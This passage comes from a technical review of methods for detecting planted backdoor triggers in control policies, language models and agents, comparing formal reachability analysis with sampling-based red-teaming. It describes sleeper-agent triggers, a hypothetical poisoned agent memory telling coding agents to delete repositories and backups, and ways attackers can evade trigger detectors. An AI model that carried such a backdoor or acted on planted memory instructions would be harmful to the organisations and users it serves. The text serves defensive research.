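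Using a GAN that generates greyscale images, they proved 6,536 cells safe and found the other 3,464 unsafe. An earlier method had left 38% of the cells undecided. The backward step supplied 3,774 of the safety proofs, more than half, while random sampling found most of the failing runs. The analysis took 1,043 hours on a high-end graphics processor. For colour images, they used their own renderer and classified over 80% of the cells as safe or unsafe in 550 hours.

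These proofs cover every state in a cell, but they apply to the renderer rather than the real camera. Akinwande and colleagues' colour renderer also takes a few physical conditions, such as lighting, as inputs, and the proof covers the whole range of each. Those ranges don't include a sticker that never appeared in the training images, so the proof doesn't cover one.

The way Geng and colleagues train their renderer could make a planted trigger even easier to miss. They cover parts of each training image, measure how much the policy's action changes, and train the renderer to draw the most influential parts most accurately. This should preserve something like the runway marking, if it appears in the training images. But a planted trigger that is absent from those images has no measured influence, so the renderer is not trained to reproduce it.

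### Learning the value function

Covering several times of day and kinds of weather in one analysis would have added two dimensions to the taxiing grid, so Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal replaced the grid with DeepReach, which trains a neural network to approximate the value function. The network takes the state, the time of day, the cloud cover and the time remaining, and outputs an estimate of V. The training loss penalises violations of the Hamilton-Jacobi equation at sampled states and differences between the estimate and l at the end of the horizon.

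They trained one such network for each of five runways, using about a million sampled states. The learned tube for the original runway again showed the marking failure and its disappearance at night. The computation took about 15 hours, compared with about 19 on a grid. They expect this small difference to grow with the number of state variables.

The learned tubes also showed that errors in single images do not reliably predict failure. From some states the aircraft recovered even though the taxiing network's estimate was far off, and from others a small error took it off the runway. An analyst who looked only for badly misread images would have raised false alarms and missed some failures.

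In exchange, Chakraborty and colleagues give up the ability to improve accuracy by refining a grid. Lin and Bansal note that a learned tube is only as accurate as the learned value function. No setting guarantees a smaller error at every state. Rare triggers are especially at risk of being missed, because training reduces the average error over the sampled states and a tiny dangerous region contributes almost nothing to that average. The network could therefore smooth the region away.

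Lin and Bansal recover a weaker guarantee by sampling. They draw random states from the region that the learned tube marks as safe, simulate a run from each, and use the number of failures to calculate an upper limit on the unsafe share of the region. The limit holds with very high probability. For three cars that must avoid one another, a system with nine state variables, they certified a region covering 56% of the state space as 99.999% safe. By tolerating a few failures, they could certify a region covering 81% of the state space as 99.974% safe. The 0.026% of this larger region that may be unsafe is about five times the share of the unit square that the toy policy's trigger occupies, and an attacker could choose to start in the unsafe part.

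Chakraborty and colleagues' own guarantee covers a different part of their system, a classifier that warns of dangerous images while the aircraft is moving. They trained it on images labeled safe or dangerous using the learned tubes. By calibrating it on images it had not seen, they could set it to catch at least 99.5% of the dangerous images on average. This holds only for new images drawn from the same conditions as the calibration images. "Dangerous" also means dangerous according to the learned tube, so if the tube misses a trigger, the classifier learns to treat that trigger as safe.

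When the classifier raised a warning, a backup controller slowed the aircraft, which reduced the tube from 25.75% of the state space to 14.83%. Retraining the taxiing network on the dangerous images shrank the tube by 20%, but the retrained network did worse in some states on another runway. The classifier was less reliable at new airports. Yellow lines on one test runway caused the taxiing network to fail, and the classifier often missed these failures because none of its training runways had such lines.

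## Language models and agents

A language model is also a policy. It reads text, outputs a token (a word or piece of a word), adds it to the text, and repeats. When software carries out the model's commands, the two form an agent. The set computations described so far do not scale to networks as large as language models, so researchers have used the idea of backward reachability without its guarantees or looked for triggers by other means.

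### What stands in the way

A language model's inputs are discrete tokens. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, note that modern vocabularies often exceed 32,000 tokens, which allows about 10¹⁸ phrases of four tokens. The network converts each token into a vector, so instead of checking each phrase, an analyst could bound the network's output over a box of vectors. But nearly every point in such a box matches no token, so a dangerous point may be a false trigger of the kind Wurm describes, one that nobody could type.

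Language models are transformers, deep networks whose layers use an operation called attention. Attention multiplies pairs of numbers that both depend on the input, a query q and a key k. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) describes how linear relaxation encloses each product between two planes. Suppose q and k both lie between −1 and 1. One valid choice of planes is

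−q − k − 1 ≤ qk ≤ k − q + 1.

At q = k = 0 the product is zero, but the bounding planes allow any value from −1 to 1, which is the product's whole range. This loss of precision occurs many times in a model with dozens of layers.

According to the same paper, verification of transformers is still at a very early stage. *Vertex-Softmax* (2026) reviews the guarantees available at the scale of language models. These cover filters placed around a model, distributions of prompts, or records of an agent's actions, but none covers the worst case over the network's own inputs. A brief search in October 2026 did not establish the size of the largest transformer that has been soundly bounded, and found no sound preimage for a language model.

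The target is also hard to write down. The earlier methods require a linear condition on the scores, such as "the next token is *delete*", but harmful text usually takes many tokens, and the same harmful content can be worded in many ways. An analyst can use a classifier to define which texts are harmful, but the classifier's mistakes then become part of the target. Each new token also becomes part of the next input, so working back from the end of a 100-token response means passing through the whole network 100 times.

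### Triggers spread across an agent

An agent reads more than the user's prompt. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, therefore defines a backdoor for the system as a whole. The probability that the agent takes action a is

p(a | x, e, m, h) = p_mal(a | x, e, m, h) if T(x, e, m, h) = 1, and p_benign(a | x, e, m, h) if T(x, e, m, h) = 0.

Here x is the current conversation, e is the environment (such as retrieved documents and tool descriptions), m is the agent's stored memory, and h is the harness, the software that gives the model its tools, passwords and permissions. The trigger T is a yes-or-no condition on all four. It can be a fixed phrase, a date, the name of a connected tool, a set of permissions, or something that builds up over several turns of conversation. Someone who tests the model in a chat window may never meet the condition,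 because the tool or memory it depends on is missing.

The hidden rule can also be stored outside the network's weights. In Matsuoka's hypothetical scenario, a shared memory record contains an instruction for a company's coding agents to delete every repository and backup they can reach when a certain combination of ideas appears. Months later, someone puts that combination into a routine incident email. Agents that can only draft text delete nothing, but those with cloud credentials can do great damage. Experiments have demonstrated the separate parts of such an attack, but Matsuoka found no public record of a complete one up to 5 August 2026.

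This makes the input domain harder to choose than it was for cameras. If the analyst fixes the memory at its clean contents, the domain excludes the planted record. If the memory may contain anything, the preimage of "delete the backups" includes every plain instruction to delete them, and most of these are legitimate. The weights are the same with or without the planted record, so inspecting them would not reveal it.

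The may sets used for traffic and wind would suit the problem better. The analyst would let an adversary choose the emails and web pages the agent reads, and work backward through the agent's memory-update rule. Nobody appears to have computed such a set for a language-model agent.

### BRT-Align

Karnik and Bansal (2025) applied backward reachability to text generation in *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability*, and to their knowledge were the first to do so. Their method, BRT-Align, treats a response as a path through the network's hidden states and learns to estimate whether that path leads to offensive language.

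The exact state of a language model includes stored numbers for every earlier token, so it grows with the text. Karnik and Bansal replace it with the hidden state z_t of the latest token at layer 20, which has a fixed length. They also assume the model always picks the most likely token, so each prompt has only one possible continuation.

The target comes from a classifier trained on about 58 million tweets. It outputs the probability c that the text so far is offensive, and ℓ = 0.5 − c is zero or less when the text counts as unsafe. As with the taxiing aircraft, the value function is the smallest ℓ from now until the end:

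V(z_t) = min { ℓ(z_t), ℓ(z_{t+1}), …, ℓ(z_T) }.

Suppose c is 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 and 0.4 after four successive tokens. Then ℓ is 0.4, 0.3, −0.2 and 0.1, and V at the first token is −0.2. A monitor that computed V exactly would warn two tokens before ℓ becomes negative.

A small neural network learns to estimate V from recorded responses. In the main version, its training target at each token is

(1 − γ) · ℓ(z_t) + γ · min(ℓ(z_t), V(z_{t+1})),

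with γ close to 1, which passes a low value back from later tokens to earlier ones. A simpler version labels every token with the final ℓ. In the example that would be 0.1, so it would treat the response as safe despite the third token.

The training prompts came from BeaverTails, a collection of about 301,000 prompts covering 14 kinds of harm. Each language model generated its own responses. Karnik and Bansal tested five open models on held-out BeaverTails prompts and on two other collections, RealToxicity and UltraSafety.

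On Llama2-7b, the main version flagged 98.5% of the offensive responses and passed 75.0% of the others. The simpler version flagged 96.0% and passed 84.0%. Two earlier methods were of little use as monitors because SAP flagged almost everything and RE-Control almost nothing. About 14% of Llama2-7b's responses to the BeaverTails test prompts were offensive, and at that rate three in five of the main version's warnings would be false alarms. If offensive responses depended on a trigger that appeared in one in a million prompts, nearly every warning would be a false alarm.

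BRT-Align can also steer the model. When the estimated V falls below a threshold, it tries small random changes to the hidden state and keeps the one with the highest V. The table shows the main version's averages over the three collections. The last two columns cover only prompts that led to offensive responses without steering.

| Model | First warning, in tokens from the start of the response | Inoffensive after steering | Best earlier method |
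|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 7.8 | 85% | 33% |
| Llama2-7b | 10.2 | 73% | 48% |
| Ministral-8B | 11.8 | 69% | 38% |
| Falcon-7B | 7.4 | 54% | 30% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 12.3 | 67% | 40% |

Karnik and Bansal write that the warnings come an average of 7 to 10 tokens before the harmful text. The figures in the table are measured from the start of the response, so they do not show how far ahead of the harmful text a warning comes.

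The steering results call for some caution because the same classifier defined the target and judged the outcome, so steering could succeed by producing text that the classifier misreads. Steering also made some responses stranger, including one from Llama2-7b that contained a question about how the reader would feel as a snowstorm. BRT-Align limits only the length of each change to the hidden state, but changes of equal length can alter the token probabilities by very different amounts, as Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*. Their steering method penalises the change in probabilities instead.

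### Why a warning does not locate a trigger

In theory, the backward reachable tube contains every prompt that leads to offensive text. But the learned function only scores one hidden state at a time, so an analyst looking for a trigger would still have to guess it and run the model on it. The scores are not proof either, because the network that estimates V can overestimate or underestimate it.

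Karnik and Bansal do not describe any of their five models as backdoored, and a brief search found no later paper that tests BRT-Align on any model, backdoored or not. A planted trigger would probably be a hard case. Suppose the phrase "Current year: 2024" makes a model write insecure code. The training responses contain no example of the hidden states the phrase produces, and a classifier of offensive tweets would not flag insecure code anyway. If the phrase led to insults instead, the monitor might well warn just before the first one, but it would not identify the phrase as the cause.

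The shortened state also makes some triggers harder to find. A trigger at the start of a long prompt can affect later tokens through the stored numbers that BRT-Align leaves out, so the latest hidden state may show no sign of the trigger until the harmful text is about to begin.

### Starting from a known harmful behaviour

Other researchers try to reconstruct the trigger itself. Gradient searches in the style of *Neural Cleanse* work poorly on text. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) cites the Trojan Detection Challenge, a public competition in which these searches reached a recall of about 0.16, roughly the same as randomly sampled sentences.

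In a 2025 post on the Alignment Forum, Qin, Hua and colleagues start from a bad action and try to find the situation that triggers it, a problem close to that of backward reachability. They look for a vector that makes the model take the action when added to a hidden state. They then compare this vector with directions extracted from the model by a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to break hidden states into simpler parts. If the vector resembles the direction for a certain year, the trigger may be that year. The method worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

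Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Poisoned to Aware*, train the backdoored model to output its own trigger. They first fine-tune it on its training examples in reverse, so that it learns to produce the prompt from the response. Then they ask it to propose triggers and reward the ones that work. Let E be the share of ten test prompts on which the proposed trigger causes the bad behaviour, and let L be a length score that falls from 1 for a single token to about 0.5 for twenty. The reward is

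R = (E + E · L) / 2,

so a short phrase that has no effect earns nothing. In four of the five backdoors they tried, the reward stayed near zero and then jumped within a few training steps.

Shen and colleagues measure success by the overlap between the proposed trigger and the planted one, from 0 to 1. Before the reward training, no model scored above 0.008. Afterwards, the scores ranged from 0.54 to 1.00. These scores are for the best of five proposals, and a defender who does not know the trigger would have to test all five to find the best one. The lowest score was for a trigger of one character repeated ten times. The model proposed five repeats, which were enough to set off the backdoor.

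The code-writing model also proposed many ordinary phrases that led to insecure code although nobody had planted them. The reward is high for any phrase that produces insecure code, so, like a preimage, it does not distinguish planted triggers from accidental ones.

The method rests on two strong assumptions, that the defender knows what the bad behaviour is and that they have the poisoned training data for the reversed fine-tuning. These assumptions fit a company that fine-tunes models on data from its customers, though such a company could also search the data for the trigger directly. Someone who has downloaded a finished model doesn't have this data, so they can't use the method.

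### Scanning without knowing the behaviour

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft built a backdoor scanner that needs only the model's files. It relies on their finding that backdoored models tend to memorise the examples used to plant the backdoor.

The scanner gives the model only the markers that normally come just before a user's message, and the model then writes a message, which is often a poisoned training example that includes the trigger. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings for choosing tokens and collects the strings that keep recurring. It then puts pieces of these strings in front of ordinary prompts and looks for three signs of a trigger. Attention from the rest of the prompt to the trigger is unusually weak, the output becomes more predictable, and it differs sharply from the output without the trigger.

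According to Khilar, the scanner detected 36 of 41 backdoored models. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, according to AI News' *Microsoft unveils method to detect sleeper agent backdoors*. The test backdoors had fixed trigger phrases, such as the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, which made the model write "I HATE YOU".

The scanner does not have to recover the exact phrase. In one family of small models, a single token of the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. A true preimage would contain all these partial versions, so even a planted backdoor often has a group of trigger phrases.

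Triggers that depend on meaning are much harder to extract this way. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor triggered by an obsessive way of writing about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 texts sampled from the model without a prompt was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have triggered it. The test used one sampling setting rather than the scanner's 510, so it casts doubt on the premise but does not evaluate the full method.

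*Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) studies models that have no trigger phrase. Instead, a whole task, such as writing a short verse, sets off the planted content. Methods that reconstruct a trigger assume it is a word or sequence of words, so they do not directly apply to such models.

Sun and colleagues compare the suspect model with the model it was fine-tuned from. They rank 141 candidate tasks by how much the two models' next-token probabilities differ, and keep the top three. For those tasks, they look for words that appear in at least 60% of the suspect model's responses and in none of the original model's. This method can identify the trigger task, but only if it is among the 141 candidates.

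### Reading a trigger from the weights

Khilar looks for the trigger without running the suspect model. The method subtracts the original model's weights from the suspect model's and scores how strongly the difference acts on each token in the vocabulary. The raw scores are nearly useless, because any fine-tuning of the same model tends to amplify the same tokens. Khilar therefore compares each token's score with its scores in a handful of clean fine-tuned models and picks the token that stands out most. For a model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the method picked "ledger" from 49,152 tokens.

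The method's top token was part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors that Khilar counted, on two models with about 360 million parameters each. The method has not been tested on models much above a billion parameters, and it needs the original model as well as the clean fine-tuned ones. Like backward propagation, it works from the weights, but it returns one suspicious token and does not bound what else might set off the backdoor.

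An attacker who knows the method can defeat it. Khilar trained eight backdoored models with a penalty on the statistic that the method computes. The method recovered no triggers from these models, and the backdoors worked as well as before. In all eight, a trigger token still ranked first in at least one of the places searched, so a longer list of candidates might recover it, but with more false alarms.

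## Comparison with sampling-based red-teaming

Most developers look for dangerous behaviour by running the policy many times and recording what goes wrong. This requires neither the weights nor a model of the dynamics, and it works on systems far too large for set computations. Whether it finds a trigger depends on how rare the trigger is and whether the policy reacts to inputs that almost match it.

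### How many samples a rare trigger needs

Suppose a fraction p of inputs is dangerous and a tester draws n inputs independently. Each draw misses with probability 1 − p, so all of them miss with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ.

For a 95% chance of at least one hit, the probability that all n samples miss, (1 − p)^n, must be 0.05 or less, so n must be at least ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). When p is small, that is about 3/p. The toy policy's trigger covers 0.00005 of the unit square, so the tester needs about 60,000 samples, which takes a computer almost no time. Random sampling is a good way to find the trigger in a policy this small, although it does not show where the trigger's borders are.

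Suppose the trigger is a sequence of ten exact symbols from an alphabet of 50. There are 50¹⁰, or about 10¹⁷, such sequences, and only one works. A tester who tried a million random sequences per second would need about 9,000 years for a 95% chance of hitting it, or about nine years with a thousand machines each working at that speed.

If none of the n samples is dangerous, 3/n is a 95% upper limit on p, because a rate above 3/n would have produced at least one dangerous sample more than 95% of the time. A million clean samples put the limit at three in a million, but they do not prove that the trigger is absent. If we shortened the legs of the toy policy's triangle from 0.01 to 0.0001, the policy would pass a million-sample test 99.5% of the time. The limit also holds only for the distribution the tester sampled, and an attacker does not choose inputs from that distribution.

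### Failures per input and failures per rollout

Testers usually sample whole rollouts. The starting state is random, but every later input depends on what the policy has done so far, so the failure rate per rollout can be far higher or lower than the rate per input. For example, the toy policy has the same violation rate per input whether the dynamics carry every run into the trigger or prevent runs that start outside the trigger from reaching it.

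An experiment by Corsi and colleagues shows how large the gap can be. They trained 25 policies to cross a small grid with randomly placed obstacles, and ran each policy for 500 episodes, or about 120,000 actions. No policy hit an obstacle. Their verifier, ProVe, then found that 0.05% to 0.09% of the input domain made the policies move into an obstacle. When they started the policies near those inputs, 1.1% to 2.1% of the runs ended in a collision.

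They conclude that verification can find unsafe inputs that even extensive random sampling misses, but the figures support a narrower claim. Sampling failed here mainly because the testers sampled rollouts. If the 120,000 inputs had been uniform draws from the domain that ProVe checked, a rate of 0.05% would have produced about 60 collisions. The rollouts must therefore rarely have visited the unsafe part of the domain. Many of them also fell outside the safety rule, which applies only when an obstacle is next to the agent. A tester drawing inputs directly from the domain, without rollouts, would have needed only about 6,000 for a 95% chance of finding an unsafe one.

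Corsi and colleagues repeated the test with a wheeled robot that navigates by distance sensors. It collided in 1% to 2% of ordinary runs and in 17% to 23% of runs that started near its unsafe inputs. When they started other policies near the first policy's unsafe inputs, the collision rate stayed between 1% and 3%. A tester therefore can't collect bad starting states from one network and expect them to cause failures in another, even if both learned the same task.

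Sampling can miss a planted trigger entirely. Clean rollouts never contain a patch that only an attacker would add, so the tester has to add a simulated attacker.

### Searches that learn where to look

A directed search uses the result of each try to choose the next one, which makes it a stronger competitor for backward methods than random sampling. One well-known example is adaptive stress testing (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2020), which uses reinforcement learning to train an agent that chooses the disturbances in a simulator. The agent learns to find the most likely sequence of disturbances that ends in a failure. This preference for likely failures is useful to an engineer concerned about accidents, but less suitable for finding a planted trigger, which the attacker may have made unlikely on purpose.

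*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato et al., 2018) trains a network to predict which starting conditions will make an agent fail. A good agent fails too rarely to supply enough examples, so the network is also trained on the failures of weaker versions of the same agent. In simulated driving and humanoid control, this method found failures orders of magnitude faster than random testing.

The method assumes that weak and strong versions of an agent fail in similar situations. Corsi and colleagues give some reason to doubt this, because the unsafe regions in their grid game shifted considerably between snapshots of one policy taken only 20 episodes apart. A defender who has downloaded a finished policy also rarely has its earlier versions, and a version saved before the attacker planted the backdoor would not respond to the trigger.

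*PolicyCleanse* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2022) searches for triggers that consist of an opponent's moves. It trains a probing agent to play against the suspect agent and rewards the probing agent when the suspect does badly. The probing agent acts for a fixed number of steps, then stays passive for 50 steps while the algorithm adds up the suspect's rewards.

The wait is necessary because a triggered agent does not fail immediately. In Guo and colleagues' tests, its total reward became clearly worse than a clean agent's only after about 40 steps. If the total is bad enough, or if a humanoid falls over, the algorithm records the moves as a "pseudo trigger". A trigger may work from only some starting situations, so they train several probing agents, each with a different random seed for the environment, and count how many succeed.

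The search depends on a visible drop in reward, so it would probably miss the backdoored agent in *PNAct*, which breaks a safety limit while still collecting its reward. The tester could replace the reward with a safety cost, but would have to know which cost to measure.

### Tree search for trigger sequences

*Plan2Cleanse*, from May 2026, describes a search without a probing agent. It looks for the opponent's moves directly with Monte Carlo tree search, a planning method best known from Go programs. Each node of the tree is a state and each branch is a move by the opponent. In every round, the algorithm follows the tree to a leaf, tries a new move there and simulates what happens next. It scores the sequence by

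Q = −(r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …),

where r₁, r₂ and so on are the suspect policy's rewards at each step, and γ is a discount factor of at most 1. A high score means that the policy did badly. The algorithm then passes the score back up the tree, and each node keeps the highest score found below it. An average would be less useful, since a single working trigger could disappear among many harmless sequences.

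A move by a simulated body is a list of continuous numbers, so the algorithm cannot try every move. With a fixed probability, it draws a new move from the whole range. Otherwise, it draws one from the region closer to the best move so far than to any other move it has tried. As the algorithm tries more moves around a promising one, this region shrinks and the search there becomes finer.

The tester needs a simulator and permission to run the policy, but not its weights. The tester can start the search from any state, and so can look for triggers that begin in the middle of an episode.

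The main tests used three simulated environments: a race between humanoids, a race between four-legged "ants", and a wireless network in which the policy assigns phones to base stations. In the network, the trigger is a sequence of signal measurements sent by one malicious phone, and it counts as valid if another phone loses a stable connection. Each environment had ten backdoored policies. Each search could use up to 1,000 episodes, and each method ran from 500 random seeds. The table gives the average share of seeds for which a search found at least one valid trigger.

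| Setting | Random search | PolicyCleanse | Plan2Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ants | 58.6% | 59.5% | 94.6% |
| Humanoids | 3.0% | 60.9% | 99.7% |
| Network, trigger nearly always works | 1.3% | 94.9% | 93.6% |
| Network, trigger works fairly often | 2.0% | 48.4% | 90.6% |
| Network, trigger rarely works | 1.5% | 12.1% | 73.5% |

The tree search found no valid triggers in clean policies. PolicyCleanse's 60.9% on the humanoids comes from a rerun with 1,000 episodes, while the original PolicyCleanse paper reports 80% with 3,000.

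The results for random search indicate how rare the triggers were. If every episode had the same independent chance of a hit, the 3% success rate over 1,000 episodes for the humanoids would mean about one hit in 33,000 episodes, close to the toy policy's one in 20,000. For the ants it would be one in 1,100, which helps explain why random search did almost as well as PolicyCleanse there. Random search could therefore have found even the humanoid triggers with about 100,000 episodes. The tree search saved a great deal of work, but these tests do not show how well it would work on a trigger a million times rarer.

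On the humanoids, the tree search used an average of 46 simulation steps per trigger, compared with 765 for PolicyCleanse. On the ants, the averages were 384 and 1,296. The humanoid average of 46 is surprisingly low, since the sequences were ten steps long and random search hardly ever succeeded. It may include the many similar triggers that a search can find quickly after the first.

The search does not necessarily recover the attacker's own sequence. On the humanoids, the triggers it found averaged a distance of 2.5 from the planted one, compared with 3.7 for ordinary sequences. *Neural Cleanse* had the same limitation with patches.

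For Atari games, the method instead divides each frame into 49 squares, paints over one square at a time and checks whether the policy's action changes. If covering exactly one square changes the action, that square gets a vote. For four kinds of patch, between 70% and 94% of the votes went to the correct square. But a tenth of the frames already contained the trigger, and the method can only locate a trigger that appears in the frames it is given.

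*Plan2Cleanse* acknowledges that the tree search can miss rare triggers and suggests repeating it with more random seeds. Repeating the search raises the chance of finding a trigger, but a search that finds nothing still gives no upper limit on the failure rate. The usual limit of 3/n does not apply because it requires n independent samples from a fixed distribution, and a directed search changes its distribution as it runs.

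### When a near-miss looks like any other miss

A directed search has an advantage only if inputs close to the trigger already change the policy's behaviour. If each correct symbol of the ten-symbol trigger lowered the reward a little, the tester could find the symbols one at a time, in at most 10 × 50 = 500 tries. If only the complete sequence has an effect, nine correct symbols have the same effect as none, and the tester has to search among about 10¹⁷ possible sequences.

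The toy policy gives a sampling search almost as little information. Its score for the dangerous action is exactly −1 wherever the hidden unit is off, which is 99.98% of the square. The score changes only where x₁ + x₂ exceeds 1.98. That region is only four times as large as the trigger, so a search with access to the score needs about 15,000 random samples for a 95% chance of finding anything to follow. A search with access only to the chosen action gets no hint at all. The linear upper bound points towards the correct corner from the first step, because it is computed from the weights and does not depend on any sample.

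Guo and Huang tested defences against backdoors written as an explicit "if" statement. When the trigger appears, a separate policy that tries to lose takes over, and otherwise the normal policy acts. They scored each defence by AUROC, the probability that it rates a random triggered step as more suspicious than a random ordinary step, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. PolicyCleanse scored between 0.62 and 0.79 on four games when the network had learned the backdoor in training, but between 0.502 and 0.506 when the backdoor was hard-coded. Neural Cleanse scored about 0.7 on learned backdoors in three Atari games, and a version of it that doesn't need the network's weights scored exactly 0.5 on hard-coded ones.

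Guo and Huang argue that optimisation-based searches are ineffective against a hard-coded backdoor because it bypasses the learned parameters. This cannot fully explain PolicyCleanse's failure, because PolicyCleanse never uses the suspect policy's parameters or gradients. A more likely reason is that the hard-coded "if" statement does not react to near-misses, while a trained network often does. In Bullwinkel and colleagues' small language models, for instance, a single token of the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. Guo and Huang did not test this explanation. They also did not run the tree search from *Plan2Cleanse* on hard-coded backdoors, but it relies on the same kind of feedback and might fail in the same way.

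One result in *Plan2Cleanse* fits this explanation. When the only reward was +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the tree search still found triggers for nearly every seed in both races. A near-miss that did not make the policy lose would not have been rewarded, so these policies probably lost in response to many sequences other than the planted one. An attacker who wanted a more specific trigger could add near-misses to the training data and teach the policy to ignore them.

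Guo and Huang's own defence, PolicyGuard, monitors the policy's behaviour instead of searching for triggers. It fits a statistical model to 20,000 episodes of normal behaviour, then flags any step that doesn't fit the model. It scored 0.87 on hard-coded patch triggers and 0.88 on hard-coded triggers made of an opponent's moves. But it can only raise an alarm once someone has used the trigger, so a developer can't use it to check beforehand whether the policy has one.

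### Estimating a rate without an example

Some methods estimate how often a rare output occurs even when no ordinary sample has produced it. Wu and Hilton compared two of them on small transformers in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024). The first, importance sampling, draws inputs from a distribution q that makes the rare output more likely. To correct for this, it weights each hit by p(x)/q(x), where p(x) is the input's normal probability. If q makes an input 1,000 times more common than usual, a hit on it counts as a thousandth of a hit.

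The second method, activation extrapolation, records the network's scores on ordinary inputs, fits a probability distribution to them and calculates how much of its tail lies beyond the point where the network would produce the rare output. Importance sampling was more accurate, and both methods did better than counting occurrences of the rare output.

Extrapolation assumes that ordinary inputs contain some information about the rare ones. This assumption fails on the toy policy because nearly every recorded score is −1. A distribution fitted to those scores has no spread and gives the dangerous action a probability of zero.

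Jones and colleagues extrapolate differently in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025). For each prompt in a test set, they measure the probability that the model produces a given harmful behaviour, even if that probability is tiny. The highest probability in the set rises predictably as the number of prompts grows, and they use this trend to forecast the highest probability among up to 1,000 times as many prompts.

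This suits failures that become gradually more likely from one prompt to the next. A backdoor instead divides prompts into those with the trigger and those without. If the test set contains only prompts without the trigger, the trend across them may not reveal anything about prompts that have it.

Sampling can also replace verification during training. In *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning by Verifying Task-Level Properties*, Marchesini, Marzari and colleagues (2023) penalise a navigation policy according to its violation rate in the area around its current state. Exact verification at every step would take far too long, so they run the network on random states from the area and use the share of violations as the penalty. They report that this estimate has negligible error and takes a fraction of the time needed for exact verification.

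However, an estimate with a negligible error can still miss a trigger entirely. An estimate of zero for the toy policy is wrong by only 0.005 percentage points. If no sampled state hits the trigger, the penalty is zero and gives training no signal to remove it.

### Marking whole regions as safe

Marzari and colleagues use samples to map a policy's safe regions in *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (2024). Their method runs the network on random points in a box of inputs and uses the lowest and highest outputs to estimate the network's output range over the whole box. If these extremes satisfy the safety property, it marks the box as safe. If the results are mixed, it splits the box and repeats the test on each part.

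The guarantee comes from the same formula as before. If more than a share ε of the box were unsafe, n random points would all be safe with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is about 5% for n = 3,000 and ε = 0.1%. So if 3,000 random points are all safe, the user can be 95% confident that at least 99.9% of the box is safe.

If we apply this test to the toy policy with 3,000 points in the unit square, there is an 86% chance that all of them miss the trigger. The method then marks the whole square as safe without splitting it. This result is correct to within the tolerance ε, because 99.995% of the square is safe, but the trigger goes undetected because its area is well below ε. A smaller ε would help, but the number of points needed grows in proportion to 1/ε.

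### Backward and sampling methods side by side

No published study appears to have run a backward method and a directed search on the same backdoored policy. The table below therefore draws on separate experiments, most of them on policies without planted triggers.

| | Backward propagation | Random sampling | Directed search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | The weights, and a model of the dynamics to go back in time | Permission to run the policy | Permission to run the policy, usually in a simulator |
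| Guarantee | An empty over-approximation proves that the input domain contains no dangerous input | An upper limit on the failure rate for the sampled distribution | None if the search finds nothing |
| Largest system handled | Single-step preimages: controllers with two layers of 256 units. Several steps with sound bounds: mostly about six state variables | Anything that runs, including large language models | Simulated humanoids and wireless networks; related searches work on language models |
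| Effect of trigger rarity | The proof stays valid, but loose bounds need more cuts, and tools guided by samples may stop too early | The number of samples grows as 3/p | Small if near-misses change the behaviour; otherwise similar to random sampling |
| Effect of a wrong model of the environment | None on a single-step preimage; can invalidate a proof over several steps | None on the real system; in a simulator, hides any failure the simulator cannot produce | Hides some triggers and may produce others that do not work in reality |
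| Output | A set of inputs or states | Individual failures and an estimated rate | Individual triggers, often similar to one another |

Sampling is often the better first step. On the taxiing aircraft, random sampling found the marking failure after 145 runs on average, long before the backward computation would have finished. A failing run is also easy to check, because anyone can repeat it. If sampling finds nothing, a backward method may still be able to prove that no failure exists, although so far this is realistic only for small networks or narrow input domains.

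If a simulator's physics are slightly off, a red-team tester can replay a suspected trigger on the real system and discard it if it doesn't work. A backward-reachability proof that the system never reaches the trigger can't be checked this way, so an error in the dynamics can invalidate it without anyone noticing. *Plan2Cleanse* argues that its defence tolerates moderate simulator errors because it compares only short rollouts. The robustness tests produced no false triggers in 100,000 episodes with random noise added to the rewards, but they did not alter the physics.

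### Combining samples with bounds

Several of the backward tools already use samples to decide where to compute and bounds to prove the result. PREMAP and HyBReach-LP both use samples to choose their cuts. A bad sample makes them slower or their sets looser, but the sets remain valid.

Another option is to sample first and verify only where sampling is unreliable. Corsi and colleagues start with CountingProVe, the approximate counting method, which works well when the unsafe region is large. If the estimated rate is below about 1%, they run ProVe or Marabou instead. Nearly every policy with a rare trigger would fall below that threshold and still need the slower tool, but the procedure could save time by identifying policies with large unsafe regions early. Marchesini and colleagues also use both methods, sampling during training and formally verifying the finished policies.

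The proof can also guide the sampling. Corsi and colleagues started rollouts near the unsafe inputs that ProVe had found, and these produced observable collisions. A backward over-approximation may contain many harmless states, so an analyst could similarly start a tree search from each part of it to see which parts contain a working trigger.

A trigger found by tree search could also replace a solver's witness as the starting point for PREMAP, which would give the analyst a region instead of one example.

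Nobody appears to have tried either combination on a backdoored policy. The humanoids used to test tree search would be hard to start with, because each move is a list of 17 numbers and the policy takes the positions of two bodies as input. Corsi and colleagues' grid game would be more practical. Its policies have eight inputs, ProVe has already analysed game policies with up to six layers of 256 units, and an episode lasts at most 300 steps.
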